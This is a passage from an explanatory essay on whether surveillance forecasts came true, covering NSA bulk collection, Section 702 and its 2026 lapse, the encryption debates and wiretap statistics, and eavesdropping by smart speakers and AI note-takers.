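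These are the strongest cases for the view that technology ended private telephone conversation for an entire population. The Bahamas had fewer than 400,000 people, but Afghanistan had about 30 million. According to the Post, however, analysts listened to less than 1 percent of the calls, though that was still a large number, and they sent on millions of clips each month for longer storage.

Whether those calls were still private depends on what privacy is meant to protect against. If a Bahamian woman's call to her sister was deleted after thirty days without anyone listening, nobody learned what she said. But she could not have known that, and during those thirty days an NSA analyst could have chosen to listen. In 2011, long before language models could summarise transcripts, listening to every call would have taken a huge staff, which limited how many calls were heard but not how many were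 recorded.

### What courts and legislatures changed

Congress ended the bulk collection of American phone records within two years of the first leak. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the programme went beyond what Congress had authorised. The USA FREEDOM Act became law on 2 June and brought new reporting duties (Intelligence Community News, *ODNI releases annual IC transparency report*). Under the Act, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order naming a particular person, number or account to request them. The NSA still received 151 million records in 2016 from orders covering 42 targets, because each order also covered the target's contacts and their contacts. In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting every record it had received since 2015, because the companies had sent some it had no right to receive. It stopped using the system soon afterwards,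 and the power expired in 2020.

Ending bulk collection seems to have done little harm. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the original programme concretely changed the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The NSA had less reason to fight for these records than for the content it collected abroad, so the reform is weak evidence that Congress can take away a surveillance power that agencies value highly.

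In 2001 the European Parliament's committee on ECHELON said that an intelligence system which intercepted communications permanently and at random would breach the European Convention on Human Rights. In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on British bulk interception in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a case that campaigners had brought after the Snowden leaks. The Grand Chamber held that bulk interception does not in itself breach the Convention. It still found the British rules unlawful because ministers approved the warrants instead of someone independent of government, warrant applications did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and analysts did not need prior internal approval for terms linked to an individual.

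The judges reasoned that the intrusion grows at each stage, from collecting messages to searching them to having a person read them, so safeguards matter more at the later stages. By that reasoning, a state may collect a great deal if it controls how the messages are searched and read. Britain had already changed its law by 2016 to require a judicial commissioner to approve each bulk warrant, so the ruling condemned rules that Parliament had replaced. The ruling also gave bulk collection a legal footing that it had lacked in 2001.

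### Section 702

Section 702, which Congress added to the 1978 law in 2008, is the most important American power in this field and the legal basis for PRISM. The surveillance court approves general rules once a year instead of issuing an order for each suspected spy, and the agencies choose the targets themselves. A target must be a foreigner outside the United States who is likely to have foreign intelligence. American companies must hand over the target's communications.

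The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American agencies, says this is not bulk collection because an official has to justify each target individually. That is accurate about how collection starts, but when an American writes to a target, the agencies receive the American's words too, and they can later search the stored messages for that American without a warrant. Critics object mostly to this later search.

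The number of targets has almost quadrupled since the government began publishing it. The counts below come from ODNI's first statistical release, HSToday, the ABC News article *NSA 'unmasking' of US identities picked up through FISA spikes, report says*, and ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

| Year | Estimated Section 702 targets |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 89,138 |
| 2016 | 106,469 |
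| 2017 | 129,080 |
| 2018 | 164,770 |
| 2023 | 268,590 |
| 2024 | 291,824 |
| 2025 | 349,823 |

The number of targets has risen every year except 2020, when the pandemic probably held it down, and it grew by 20 percent in 2025. In April 2025 the court approved targeting for information about the international drug trade, which may account for part of the recent growth. ODNI gives only a general list of factors to explain the increase. Even so, the targets in 2025 amount to fewer than one in 20,000 people outside the United States.

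The surveillance reaches more people than ODNI's count of targets suggests, but nobody outside the agencies can calculate how many more. ODNI counts two email addresses as two targets unless it knows that one person uses both, which inflates the number. But it can also count a whole organisation as one target, and it leaves out everyone who writes to a target. In 2014 the Washington Post examined about 160,000 intercepted conversations from Snowden's collection and found that nine in ten of the account holders were not targets. If the same ratio held in 2025, the agencies collected messages from roughly 3.5 million accounts, though this is only a guess because the Post's sample may not have been typical and was already several years old.

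The figures on searches are more informative for Americans. A surveillance court opinion released in 2023 described FBI agents searching the Section 702 database for 133 people arrested during the 2020 protests over George Floyd's murder and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Agents had misused the database more than 278,000 times. The FBI has since sharply reduced its searches for Americans. It used 119,383 search terms relating to them in 2022, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a report by the privacy site anoni.net. ODNI counted 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025.

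Most of this decline followed tighter rules. The FBI had begun to tighten its controls, and in April 2024 Congress wrote many of them into law and banned nearly all searches made solely to find evidence of a crime. ODNI also credits the caution of individual agents. The 2025 figure may be too high, because when one term in a batch of fifty concerns an American, the FBI counts all fifty. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center used another 7,724 terms that year to search the content of messages. Some Americans account for several terms, so the agencies searched for far fewer Americans in 2025 than the surveillance court found FBI agents had improperly searched for a few years earlier.

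### The lapse of June 2026

The 2024 law had renewed Section 702 for only two years. When that renewal ran out in April 2026, members of both parties who wanted a warrant requirement blocked a long renewal. A ten-day extension followed an overnight standoff, according to *Keep Pushing* (2026) by Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Another short extension kept the law in force until 12 June.

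By then Congress seemed to be moving towards a three-year renewal with moderate reforms and no warrant requirement. According to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), the talks collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had long supported the programme refused to renew it while Pulte was the president's choice. The House voted down an extension on 11 June, and the law lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008. Trump then said he would not support a renewal unless Congress also passed a voting bill (Viviani, *Trump won't back FISA renewal unless Save America Act passed too*, 2026).

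The collection continued under new rules that the surveillance court had approved on 17 March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that such approvals remain valid until they expire, even if the law behind them is no longer in force. The court had settled much the same point in 2008, when Yahoo refused an order issued under an earlier law that had lapsed. Companies that refuse to cooperate risk fines of $250,000 a day.

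The approvals run out in March 2027. In November 2026 the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law, and some members hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to act before the new Congress met because he expected it to insist on a very different version, according to Baratta (2026) in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Congress had not renewed the law by early December.

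If nothing changes, the agencies will have to show a judge probable cause for each target, as the 1978 law requires. In 2025 they did this for 606 people and groups, while they targeted 349,823 under Section 702. The lapse would then be a much larger cut than the one in 2015. But the agencies would probably look for other routes, and in June two senior senators asked the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. The lapse doesn't affect collection that the NSA carries out entirely abroad, such as the recording in the Bahamas, because Section 702 never governed it. No court approves that collection in advance, and the warrant that reformers want would protect only Americans.

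### The verdict on ECHELON

Wright claimed that the NSA intercepted every call, fax and email in Europe. ECHELON could not do this, and nobody has shown that a later programme did so in any European country. By 2011, however, the NSA could intercept all of a chosen country's telephone calls.

The wider warning, that a state would one day record the calls of a whole population, came true in the Bahamas and, if WikiLeaks was right, in Afghanistan. If the warning was that somebody would listen to all those calls, this became possible but did not happen. Analysts heard less than 1 percent of them.

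The Parliament's committee was right that the press had exaggerated ECHELON and that a shortage of analysts would keep most messages unread. Its judgment about cables was out of date by 2012 at the latest. It may already have been wrong in 2001, but this cannot be checked until the five governments release their records of cable tapping from that time.

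## Did encryption end wiretapping, as police forecast?

When Gerhard Schmid urged Europeans in 2001 to encrypt their email, American police had been warning for almost a decade that encryption would make conversation so private that a judge's warrant would be useless. This was the reverse of what Brandeis and Douglas had predicted, and the FBI came to call it "going dark".

### The Clipper chip and the law of 1994

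The FBI first worried about digital telephone exchanges, which made it harder for agents to pick one customer's calls out of the traffic. In September 1992 the administration proposed a law requiring anyone who provided electronic communications to keep new equipment from interfering with court-ordered taps. An industry memorandum in the Congressional Record's *Administration's Digital Telephony Proposal* (1992) accepted that police needed wiretaps but objected that the draft went far beyond telephones and that its costs were uncertain.

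Congress passed a narrower version in 1994, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act. It requires telephone companies to be able to isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to police, along with the numbers at each end. Regulators later extended it to broadband providers and some internet telephone services. Yates and Comey (2015) complained in *Going Dark*, their testimony as deputy attorney general and FBI director, that it still left out email, messaging apps and social networks. The act also doesn't require a company to decrypt what a customer has encrypted, unless the company supplied the encryption and has the key.

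The government had a separate plan for encryption, the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fitted between a telephone and its handset and scrambled calls to anyone with the same device. Officials persuaded AT&T to replace the device's encryption with the chip. The cryptographer Matt Blaze, who worked for AT&T's research laboratories at the time, later explained the system in Blaze (2011), *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. Each chip had its own key, and two agencies would each hold half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent its serial number and the key for that call, which was scrambled with the chip's own key. Agents tapping the line could read the serial number, collect the two halves of the chip's key, and use them to unscramble the call.

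To stop people from leaving out this block, the chip at the other end would not decrypt anything until it received a valid one. It tested validity with a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the data. The checksum was only 16 bits long, so it had 65,536 possible values. Blaze found that a computer could try fake blocks until one passed, which gave the user strong encryption without police access. *The New York Times* reported the flaw on its front page in 1994.

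New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* calls that discovery the "final death blow" to Clipper. Blaze thinks the plan would have failed anyway. Criminals had no reason to buy encryption that the government had said it could read, and a database of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves. Software was also making encryption almost free, while AT&T's Clipper device cost over $1,000. *Telekommunikationsüberwachung am Scheideweg* (2025), a German paper on access to encrypted messages, suggests another reason: much of the world's traffic was moving to the internet, where it travelled unencrypted.

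The FBI wanted more than a voluntary chip. According to EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*, the bureau's internal documents show that it favoured a ban on encryption whose keys were not held in escrow. In March 1995 its director, Louis Freeh, told Congress that unless the issue was "resolved soon", criminal conversations would become "indecipherable by law enforcement", in testimony quoted on a slide at MIT's computer science laboratory. Congress passed no ban, and in 1999 the government dropped most of its export controls on encryption.

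### "Going dark", 2011 to 2014

Freeh's forecast was wrong at first. From 2000 to 2011, police encountered encryption in 109 wiretaps and read the messages in all of them, according to *Government wiretaps were foiled by encryption for the first time in 2012*.

In *Going Dark*, Caproni (2011), then the FBI's general counsel, described a widening gap between what courts allowed agents to intercept and what they could intercept in practice. She attributed most of the difficulty to companies that had never built a way to tap their services, and told Congress that solving the problem did not require "fundamental changes in encryption technology". In 2009, for example, agents investigating a man who trafficked underage girls did not seek a tap because the social network he used had no way to carry one out. He was convicted on other evidence, but received a lighter sentence than he might have.

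Three years later encryption was the main complaint. Apple had just announced that iPhones would encrypt their contents by default, and Google planned to follow. In *Going Dark*, James Comey (2014) warned that such phones were like a closet that nobody could open, even with a court order. He described several crimes that police had solved with evidence from phones, including a hit-and-run in Sacramento in which the driver's phone placed him at the scene. Because police had got into the phone in every case, these examples showed how much evidence they could lose to encryption, but not that they had lost any yet.

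### How end-to-end encryption works

To encrypt a conversation, two phones need a shared key, and they have to agree on it over a line that somebody may be tapping. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to do this in 1976. For example, both phones might start from two public numbers, 23 and 5. Alice's phone picks a secret number, 3, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 10. Bob's phone does the same with its secret number, 7, and sends 17. Alice's phone then raises 17 to the power of 3, Bob's raises 10 to the power of 7, and after dividing by 23 both have the remainder 14, which is their key. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 10 and 17, but needs one of the secret numbers to get 14. Anyone could quickly find secret numbers this small, but AT&T's original device used numbers of more than 230 digits.

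Messaging apps use newer versions of the same idea and do the work automatically. Each phone creates a private key, which never leaves it, and sends a matching public key to the company's server. When Alice writes to Bob, her app fetches his public key, works out a shared secret and uses it to scramble the message, changing keys as the conversation goes on. The server passes on the scrambled text but can't read it, and neither can police who tap the line or serve a warrant on the company.

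Even when messages are encrypted, the company can still see who wrote to whom and when. The messages are readable on both phones, where police can find them if they unlock one, and governments have proposed client-side scanning to check them there. If a phone copies its messages to an online backup that the provider can open, police can get the conversation with a warrant for the backup. The company also hands out the public keys, so a dishonest one could substitute its own to read the messages. Users can detect this by comparing a short code, like the one the AT&T device showed on its screen in 1992.

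Apple's iMessage used end-to-end encryption from 2011. WhatsApp began adding it in 2014 and finished in April 2016, when it had about a billion users. Facebook Messenger made it the default only in December 2023. Before then, Meta was able to give police the messages that Jessica Burgess, a Nebraska mother, had exchanged with her daughter about ending a pregnancy. Burgess was sentenced to two years in prison. In *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, Whittaker (2024) uses the case to argue that the campaigners of the 1990s won the right to encrypt but not privacy, because companies went on collecting whatever they chose not to encrypt. Meredith Whittaker runs Signal, a messenger that competes with Meta's, but her argument fits the dates, since encryption had been free of most legal limits for almost seventeen years before WhatsApp finished encrypting all its users' messages.

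The spread of encryption has also reversed in places. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would remove optional end-to-end encryption from Instagram messages that May, because few people had turned it on. In Britain, Apple's customers lost a more strongly encrypted form of backup because of a government order.

### How many taps police could not read

American courts have counted wiretaps that encountered encryption since 2000. The figures below come from Blaze, *Government wiretaps were foiled by encryption for the first time in 2012*; EPIC's *Slight Decrease in Wiretaps in 2014, Encryption Not a Barrier to Investigations* (2015); The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption*; and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2024* and its count for 2025.

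| Year | Taps authorised | Taps that met encryption | Taps police could not decrypt | Share of authorised taps not decrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,194 | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| 2012 | 3,395 | 15 | 4 | 0.1% |
| 2014 | 3,554 | 25 | 4 | 0.1% |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 | 533 | 23% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 28% |

In 2015 privacy groups could fairly say that these figures contradicted the FBI. By 2025 the same series supported the FBI, and police were decrypting only 7 percent of the encrypted wiretaps they encountered.

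The 28 percent for 2025 is a share of all the taps that judges authorised, but prosecutors, who report whether a tap was encrypted, filed no reports on 329 of them. The courts' office put 681 voice taps at 49 percent of those installed, which implies about 1,390 installed taps. Prosecutors reported on nearly the same number, so missing reports explain almost all of the difference between authorised and installed taps. With this better denominator, police could not decrypt 35 percent of taps in 2025 and 31 percent in 2024.

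Even the higher share may understate the problem, because nobody counts the taps that police decide not to request. In The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015), the FBI official Amy Hess called the low figures of the time a fallacy, because agents who expected encryption did not pursue a tap. Susan Landau, a security researcher who has often disagreed with the FBI, made the same point at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Exploring Encryption and Potential Mechanisms for Authorized Government Access to Plaintext* (2016). These unrequested taps could account for some of the fall in orders since 2015, but most of that fall was in drug cases, and there is no obvious reason why only drug dealers would have switched to encrypted apps.

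The share also overstates the loss because a suspect who sends encrypted messages may make ordinary calls on the same phone. Police made 3,544 arrests from the taps of 2014, or about one per tap, and 5,633 from the smaller number of taps in 2025, or more than three per tap. A few large cases can inflate these totals, and one Florida circuit alone reported 869 of the 2025 arrests. Still, the taps that police now choose to run are clearly useful.

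The FBI's count of locked phones was much less reliable. For seven months it told the public that encryption had kept agents out of 7,775 phones in a single year. In May 2018 it admitted that the real number was between 1,000 and 2,000 and blamed programming errors, as Meyer (2018) reported in *The FBI Said Phone Encryption Was Stymying It in Almost 8,000 Cases*. That is still a lot of phones, but the bureau had argued for a change in the law using a number roughly four to eight times too high, which is a reason to be careful with its other unpublished figures.

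### A golden age of surveillance?

Peter Swire, a law professor who had advised two presidents on encryption and surveillance, thought that police were gaining more than they lost. He first made the case with Ahmad in *'Going Dark' Versus a 'Golden Age for Surveillance'* (Swire and Ahmad, 2011) and repeated it to the Senate in *Going Dark* (Swire, 2015). Mobile phones record where their owners go, message records reveal a suspect's associates, and commercial databases hold details of ordinary life that detectives in the 1980s could not have collected. People sent more than six trillion text messages in 2010, most of which the phone companies could read. Landau gave the example of US marshals, who had needed an average of 44 days to find a fugitive and needed two with mobile phone tracking.

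Police also learned to get around encryption by hacking the phone. The FBI paid a contractor, reportedly about $1 million, to open an iPhone used by one of the 2015 San Bernardino attackers. In 2020 French and Dutch police put software on handsets from EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals, and read the messages there. Blaze had expected this in 2011, when he argued that encryption is very good at stopping an agency from collecting everyone's messages but does little to protect a chosen target, because the readable text is nearly always on some computer that police can reach. But hacking a phone costs more than tapping a line, and local police can seldom afford it.

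Comey replied to Swire that metadata does not contain what people said, and that it often arrives too late when lives are at risk. Backups are often missing in the cases where police most need them, because people with something to hide are the most likely to turn them off. Yates and Comey also cited the case of a lorry driver who kidnapped and raped his girlfriend and claimed that she had consented. A video on his phone proved otherwise, which location data could not have done. The example is a good one, though in this case too police had been able to open the phone.

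Swire was right that police could learn far more about a typical suspect than they could in 1990, but Comey was also right that some cases require the content of the communication. It is hard to establish how often such cases collapse. *Going dark?* (2021) examined Dutch court judgments and concluded that courts could do their work without laws that break encryption. But judgments describe only cases that reach court, so the study could not show whether encryption had stopped investigations earlier.

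In July 2015 Swire also doubted that end-to-end encryption would ever be widely adopted, because users who lose their keys lose their messages. That forecast failed nine months later, when WhatsApp finished switching to end-to-end encryption. Its users never had to look after a key, and many kept copies of their chats in online backups, which gave police back some of the access they had lost.

### The British order to Apple

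Apple and the British government are in dispute over access to backups. Apple can normally open most of what a customer stores in iCloud, its online storage service, including a phone's backup. Customers who turn on Advanced Data Protection keep the keys on their own devices, so Apple cannot hand over a readable backup. Early in 2025 newspapers reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to keep a means of reading the iCloud data of users anywhere in the world. That February Apple withdrew the feature in Britain, though its messages and video calls stayed end-to-end encrypted.

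After American protests, the British government retreated from the worldwide demand and made a narrower one covering only British users. Apple went back to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears such cases, to fight it (Constantin, 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*). For almost two years, officials refused to say whether any order existed. On 19 November 2026, three of the tribunal's judges rejected that secrecy in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), stating that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

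The judges have not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, and its text remains secret. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027, and customers outside Britain could still turn on the feature in late November. So far the order has removed the protection from British users, but it has not given anyone a way to read the accounts of people elsewhere who use the feature.

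### Weaknesses found by AI

Encryption could also fail if somebody solves the mathematics behind it. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each AI company, while testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government before publishing, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to adopt those standards by mid-2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

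Nobody outside a small group knows whether the weaknesses affect the step in which two phones agree on a key. If they do, an agency that knew how to exploit them could read old encrypted messages it had stored. Some messaging apps, including Signal and iMessage, have already added post-quantum protection to that step. The rest would be exposed until they did the same.

### How the police forecast scores

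Encryption did not end wiretapping. In about two-thirds of the wiretaps that American prosecutors reported in 2025, police either encountered no encryption or got past it.

Freeh's 1995 warning came true only in the sense that criminals could already encrypt their calls. Over the next sixteen years, hardly any of the criminals police tapped did so, and police read the messages of the few who did. Caproni's more modest claim, that the gap between what police could legally intercept and what they could actually access would widen, came true.

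Comey's forecast partly came true. Wiretaps on people who use end-to-end encrypted messengers now almost always fail, as 486 of 525 encrypted taps did in 2025. Comey also predicted that homicide cases would stall and suspects would walk free, but this cannot be checked because no country publishes a count of investigations that failed due to encryption.

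## Do smart speakers and AI recorders listen to everyone?

Encryption protects words while they travel between two devices, but not from a microphone in the room where people are talking. In 2014 Amazon began selling the Echo, a speaker that uses a microphone and an assistant called Alexa to answer spoken questions. By 2019 Amazon had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa. Google, Apple, Microsoft and several Chinese companies sold similar speakers, so millions of households had put microphones in their own homes, which private detectives in the 1960s had to do secretly.

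### How a smart speaker works

A smart speaker's microphone is always on, but the speaker is supposed to send sound to the manufacturer only after it detects a wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google". Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, worked out how an early Echo does this by taking control of one and decrypting its traffic. A small program on the Echo compares the sound in the room with the wake word and scores the match between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.57, a light comes on and the Echo starts uploading. The upload includes about half a second of sound from before the wake word, because the Echo keeps the most recent sound in a short buffer.

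Amazon's computers then check the recording with a more powerful program. If they don't find the wake word, they signal the Echo to stop uploading, usually within a second or two. If they find it, the upload continues while they transcribe and answer the request, and ten seconds or more of speech can reach Amazon.

False matches happen because the program on the device has to be small and many ordinary sounds resemble the wake word. In 2015 researchers found that Google's assistant mistook "cocaine noodles" for "OK Google". Raising the threshold for a match would reduce these mistakes, but the speaker would then ignore owners who mumble. Amazon lowered the Echo's threshold to 0.43 when the speaker was playing music, presumably because the wake word is harder to pick out then.

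Schönherr and colleagues tested eleven speakers from eight manufacturers and found hundreds of sounds that activated them by mistake. Their analysis of network traffic suggested that a speaker's light reliably showed when it was uploading, except on a speaker made by the Chinese company Xiaomi, which seemed to upload sounds that nearly activated it without switching on its light.

### Did speakers record homes continuously?

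In 2015 the privacy group EPIC asked the American government to investigate "always on" devices as possible wiretaps. The strongest warning was that they would record homes continuously. *PowerCut and Obfuscator* (2018), a study of ways to stop a speaker from listening, described two dangers. An attacker could take over the software and use the speaker as a bug, or the speaker could mishear a conversation and record part of it. Continuous recording was clearly possible, because a fault had already made the Google Home Mini send sound to Google without stopping.

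In *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues at Northeastern University and Imperial College London measured how often smart speakers activated by mistake. They played 134 hours of dialogue from twelve television shows, more than a million words, to seven speakers in a cabinet that kept out other noise. They played all of it twice in the United States and twice in Britain. To detect activations, they filmed the speakers' lights, monitored network traffic and checked the recordings that Amazon and Google listed in users' accounts.

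Researchers found no sign that the speakers recorded constantly. The speakers activated by mistake at most 0.95 times an hour. Most of these activations were short, although on some devices one in ten lasted at least ten seconds. At the highest rate, a speaker that uploaded ten seconds of audio each time would have sent less than 0.3 percent of the audio it picked up.

The speaker with the most false activations in the American test was the Invoke, a Microsoft-powered model. It activated wrongly at 54 different points in the 134 hours, or about once every two and a half hours. At that rate, a home with four hours of talk or television a day would have almost 600 unwanted activations a year. Most did not recur reliably when the researchers replayed the same dialogue, so the owner could not easily learn to avoid them.

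The study used television dialogue, which differs from household talk, and the researchers could have missed activations that did not switch on a light. They found four activations that the camera recorded but that were missing from the companies' logs. In three of those cases, network traffic showed that the speaker had sent audio. The researchers thought such cases were too rare to suggest much secret recording.

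The press had already spread a more alarming figure of up to 19 accidental activations a day, as in TechRadar's *Your smart speaker could be listening in on your conversations by accident*. That figure came from preliminary results, which Dubois and colleagues replaced in July 2020 after improving their method.

### Do phones listen in order to sell advertisements?

Many people also suspect their phones of listening, often because they saw an advertisement for something they had just talked about. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern, called this a "persistent rumor" in The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 9.15.18* (2018), but thought the fear was probably rational, since phones have microphones and apps collect a lot of data.

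Wilson and his colleagues had tested the rumour in *Panoptispy* (Pan, Ren and colleagues, 2018). They examined the code of 17,260 Android apps and ran 9,100 of them, using software to press buttons at random while they searched the outgoing traffic for pictures, video and sound. They found 21 cases of apps uploading images or video, and none of apps uploading sound. Twelve of the 21 were leaks, meaning that users would not have expected the upload or that the app sent it without encryption. A food delivery app, for example, recorded its users' screens and sent the video to an analytics company.

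This is good evidence against widespread secret recording by ordinary Android apps in 2018, but it does not rule out the practice. The researchers did not examine what apps did in the background, and they would have missed an app that turned speech into text on the phone and sent only the text. Some apps did use the microphone in ways users would not have expected. An earlier study found 234 Android apps that listened constantly for ultrasonic beacons rather than conversation. These beacons are tones too high for people to hear, and they let companies track what users did in shops and online.

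The strongest support for the rumour came from an advertising business. In December 2023 the news site 404 Media reported that Cox Media Group, an American media company, was promoting a service called "Active Listening", which Cox claimed could pick up conversations near phones, televisions and other devices and use them to target advertisements. In 2024 the site published a Cox sales presentation that listed Google, Amazon and Facebook as partners. Google then removed Cox from its partner programme, and Amazon said it had never worked with Cox on such a service. Cox said it did not listen to conversations and used only anonymised data from other companies.

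The reporters had uncovered a sales pitch, and nobody has published evidence that the service ever captured a conversation. A company that sells advertisements has a reason to exaggerate how well it can target them. Advertisers can also guess a great deal from people's searches, purchases and locations, and people are more likely to remember an advertisement that matched a conversation than the many that didn't.

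### The people who heard the recordings

In 2019 journalists showed that staff and contractors listened to some of the recordings made by voice assistants. Bloomberg reported on the practice at Amazon in April. A few months later a worker for a Google subcontractor gave reporters at the Belgian public broadcaster VRT NWS access to more than a thousand recordings in Dutch. According to their report, *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*, 153 of these came from conversations in which nobody had given the wake command, including bedroom talk, family rows and business calls. Google had replaced users' names with serial numbers, but the reporters heard addresses in the recordings, found some of the speakers and played them their own voices. One worker had transcribed a recording of a woman in distress and had no clear instructions on what to do about it.

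The 153 accidental recordings made up roughly 15 percent of the sample, but the share among all Google's recordings may differ. Reviewers received excerpts that the software had trouble interpreting, and conversation without a command is hard to interpret. Google told the broadcaster that its experts reviewed about 0.2 percent of audio fragments. About a dozen people handled the Dutch ones.

By August reporters had found similar arrangements at Apple and Microsoft. *How Amazon, Apple, Google, and Microsoft Created an Eavesdropping Explosion* (Vanian and Pressman, 2019) described an "uncomfortable reality" behind digital assistants. Many of the companies paused the reviews after the public outcry.

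The lawsuits took much longer. Apple agreed in December 2024 to pay $95 million to settle claims over its Siri assistant, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). A federal judge gave final approval to Google's $68 million settlement on 13 October 2026, seven years after the first plaintiffs sued. That amount is about an hour and a half of revenue for Google's parent company at its 2025 rate. Google denied wrongdoing. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 1.49 million people filed claims. People who bought a Google device will probably receive between $18 and $56 each, and people whose conversations the assistant recorded by mistake will probably get between $2 and $10.

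The gap between the two payments reflects a 2022 ruling, in which the judge let the buyers sue as a group for breach of contract and unfair competition but did not let the people the assistant had recorded do the same. The plaintiffs therefore had a stronger case as buyers of a product that didn't match Google's description than as people Google had recorded.

In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, its largest penalty over Alexa, to settle federal charges that it had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely. In July 2025 a judge in Seattle allowed millions of Alexa users to sue together over unintended recordings. Earlier that year, Amazon had removed a setting that let owners of some Echo models keep recordings of their requests on the device.

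Smart speakers can record homes continuously, but the forecast that they would do so did not come true. The Google Home Mini fault proved that a speaker could do it, and an attacker who took one over might do the same to a chosen household. But the best test found that speakers sent a small fraction of what they heard, and sent it by mistake. Companies heard things they should not have in a great many homes, but never most of what people said there. The same conclusion applies to phones, though the evidence is weaker because nobody seems to have repeated the 2018 test on that scale with current apps.

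### Recorders that participants switch on

Unlike smart speakers, AI note-takers are meant to capture conversation, and the person who switches one on is usually taking part. Otter, one of the best-known, joins a video meeting as a visible participant, transcribes what everyone says and writes a summary. Granola captures sound from the user's own microphone and speakers, so it doesn't appear in the list of participants. Other companies sell pins, pendants and slim microphones that attach to a phone to record conversations in person, and smart glasses can record too.

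In September 2026, Apple introduced watches that keep a rolling buffer, as Amazon's Echo does, but for 15 seconds rather than half a second. With Live Rewind, a wearer who missed something can press the watch's crown twice to read a transcript of the last 15 seconds. Siri Recap listens for conversations and produces a title, a summary and key points. *Audio Intelligence* (Tsai, 2026) collects Apple's description of the features and reactions to it. Apple stressed that the watch does not create or store audio recordings, that owners have to turn the features on, and that a chime sounds when somebody uses Live Rewind, even if the watch is on silent. The Live Rewind text disappears about 30 seconds after the screen dims unless the wearer saves it.

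People have always been able to repeat what others told them, and Osborn's visitor carried a recorder in the 1960s. AI reduces the work needed to make a recording useful. Few people would listen again to an hour-long meeting, but anyone can search a transcript. *AI Meeting Assistants* (Thomas and Pregasen, 2026), written by two lawyers for companies that use these tools, warns that conversations that used to vanish can become a permanent, searchable record. The company that makes the tool may keep a copy, and opponents in a lawsuit may be able to demand one.

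Lindsay Waninger's case shows how such a record can reach someone the speakers did not choose. Her employer, Marathon Engineering, dismissed her in February 2025 in a remote meeting that the AI note-taker Fireflies was transcribing. After she left the call, her three colleagues kept talking, believing they were in private, and the transcription continued. Fireflies then sent her the whole transcript. According to Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026), it included a colleague's hope that her replacement would be a "relatively strapping young man". In August 2026 she sued under New Jersey's discrimination law, not over wiretapping. The transcript may help her show that the company treated her unfairly.

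### How many people use them?

Most reports on how widely people use AI recorders rely on anecdotes. A Wall Street Journal article from the summer of 2026, excerpted in beSpacific's *This Conversation Is Being Recorded. They All Are*, declared that "gone are the days of any interaction being private by default". The newspaper quoted a San Francisco venture capitalist who said founders put their phones on the table and inched them towards him. The Next Web's *People are quietly recording every conversation they have with AI* repeats the newspaper's example of a startup founder who records first dates and asks the AI model Claude how they went. Others told the newspaper they secretly recorded therapy sessions and dinners with friends. Most of these people work in technology, where one would expect the habit to appear first.

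The available numbers are large but hard to interpret:

| Product | Company's figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Otter | About 25 million users by 2025, and more than a billion meetings since 2016 | How many users are still active, and how many people they recorded |
| Plaud, a recorder that attaches to a phone | More than a million users by 2025 | How often they use it, and whether others know |
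| Meta's smart glasses | More than 7 million pairs sold in 2025 | How many owners record conversations, since most buy them for photographs, music and calls |

Otter's billion meetings average roughly 300,000 a day over nine years, though the recent daily figure must be higher. People hold billions of conversations a day, so even ten times that number would be a tiny share of all talk. The share could be much higher among office workers on video calls. The table leaves out the transcription built into meeting software from Zoom, Microsoft and Google, which may well account for more recording than all three products it lists. Granola raised $125 million in 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 billion, but that valuation reflects what investors expect rather than how many people use it.

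### Who has to agree?

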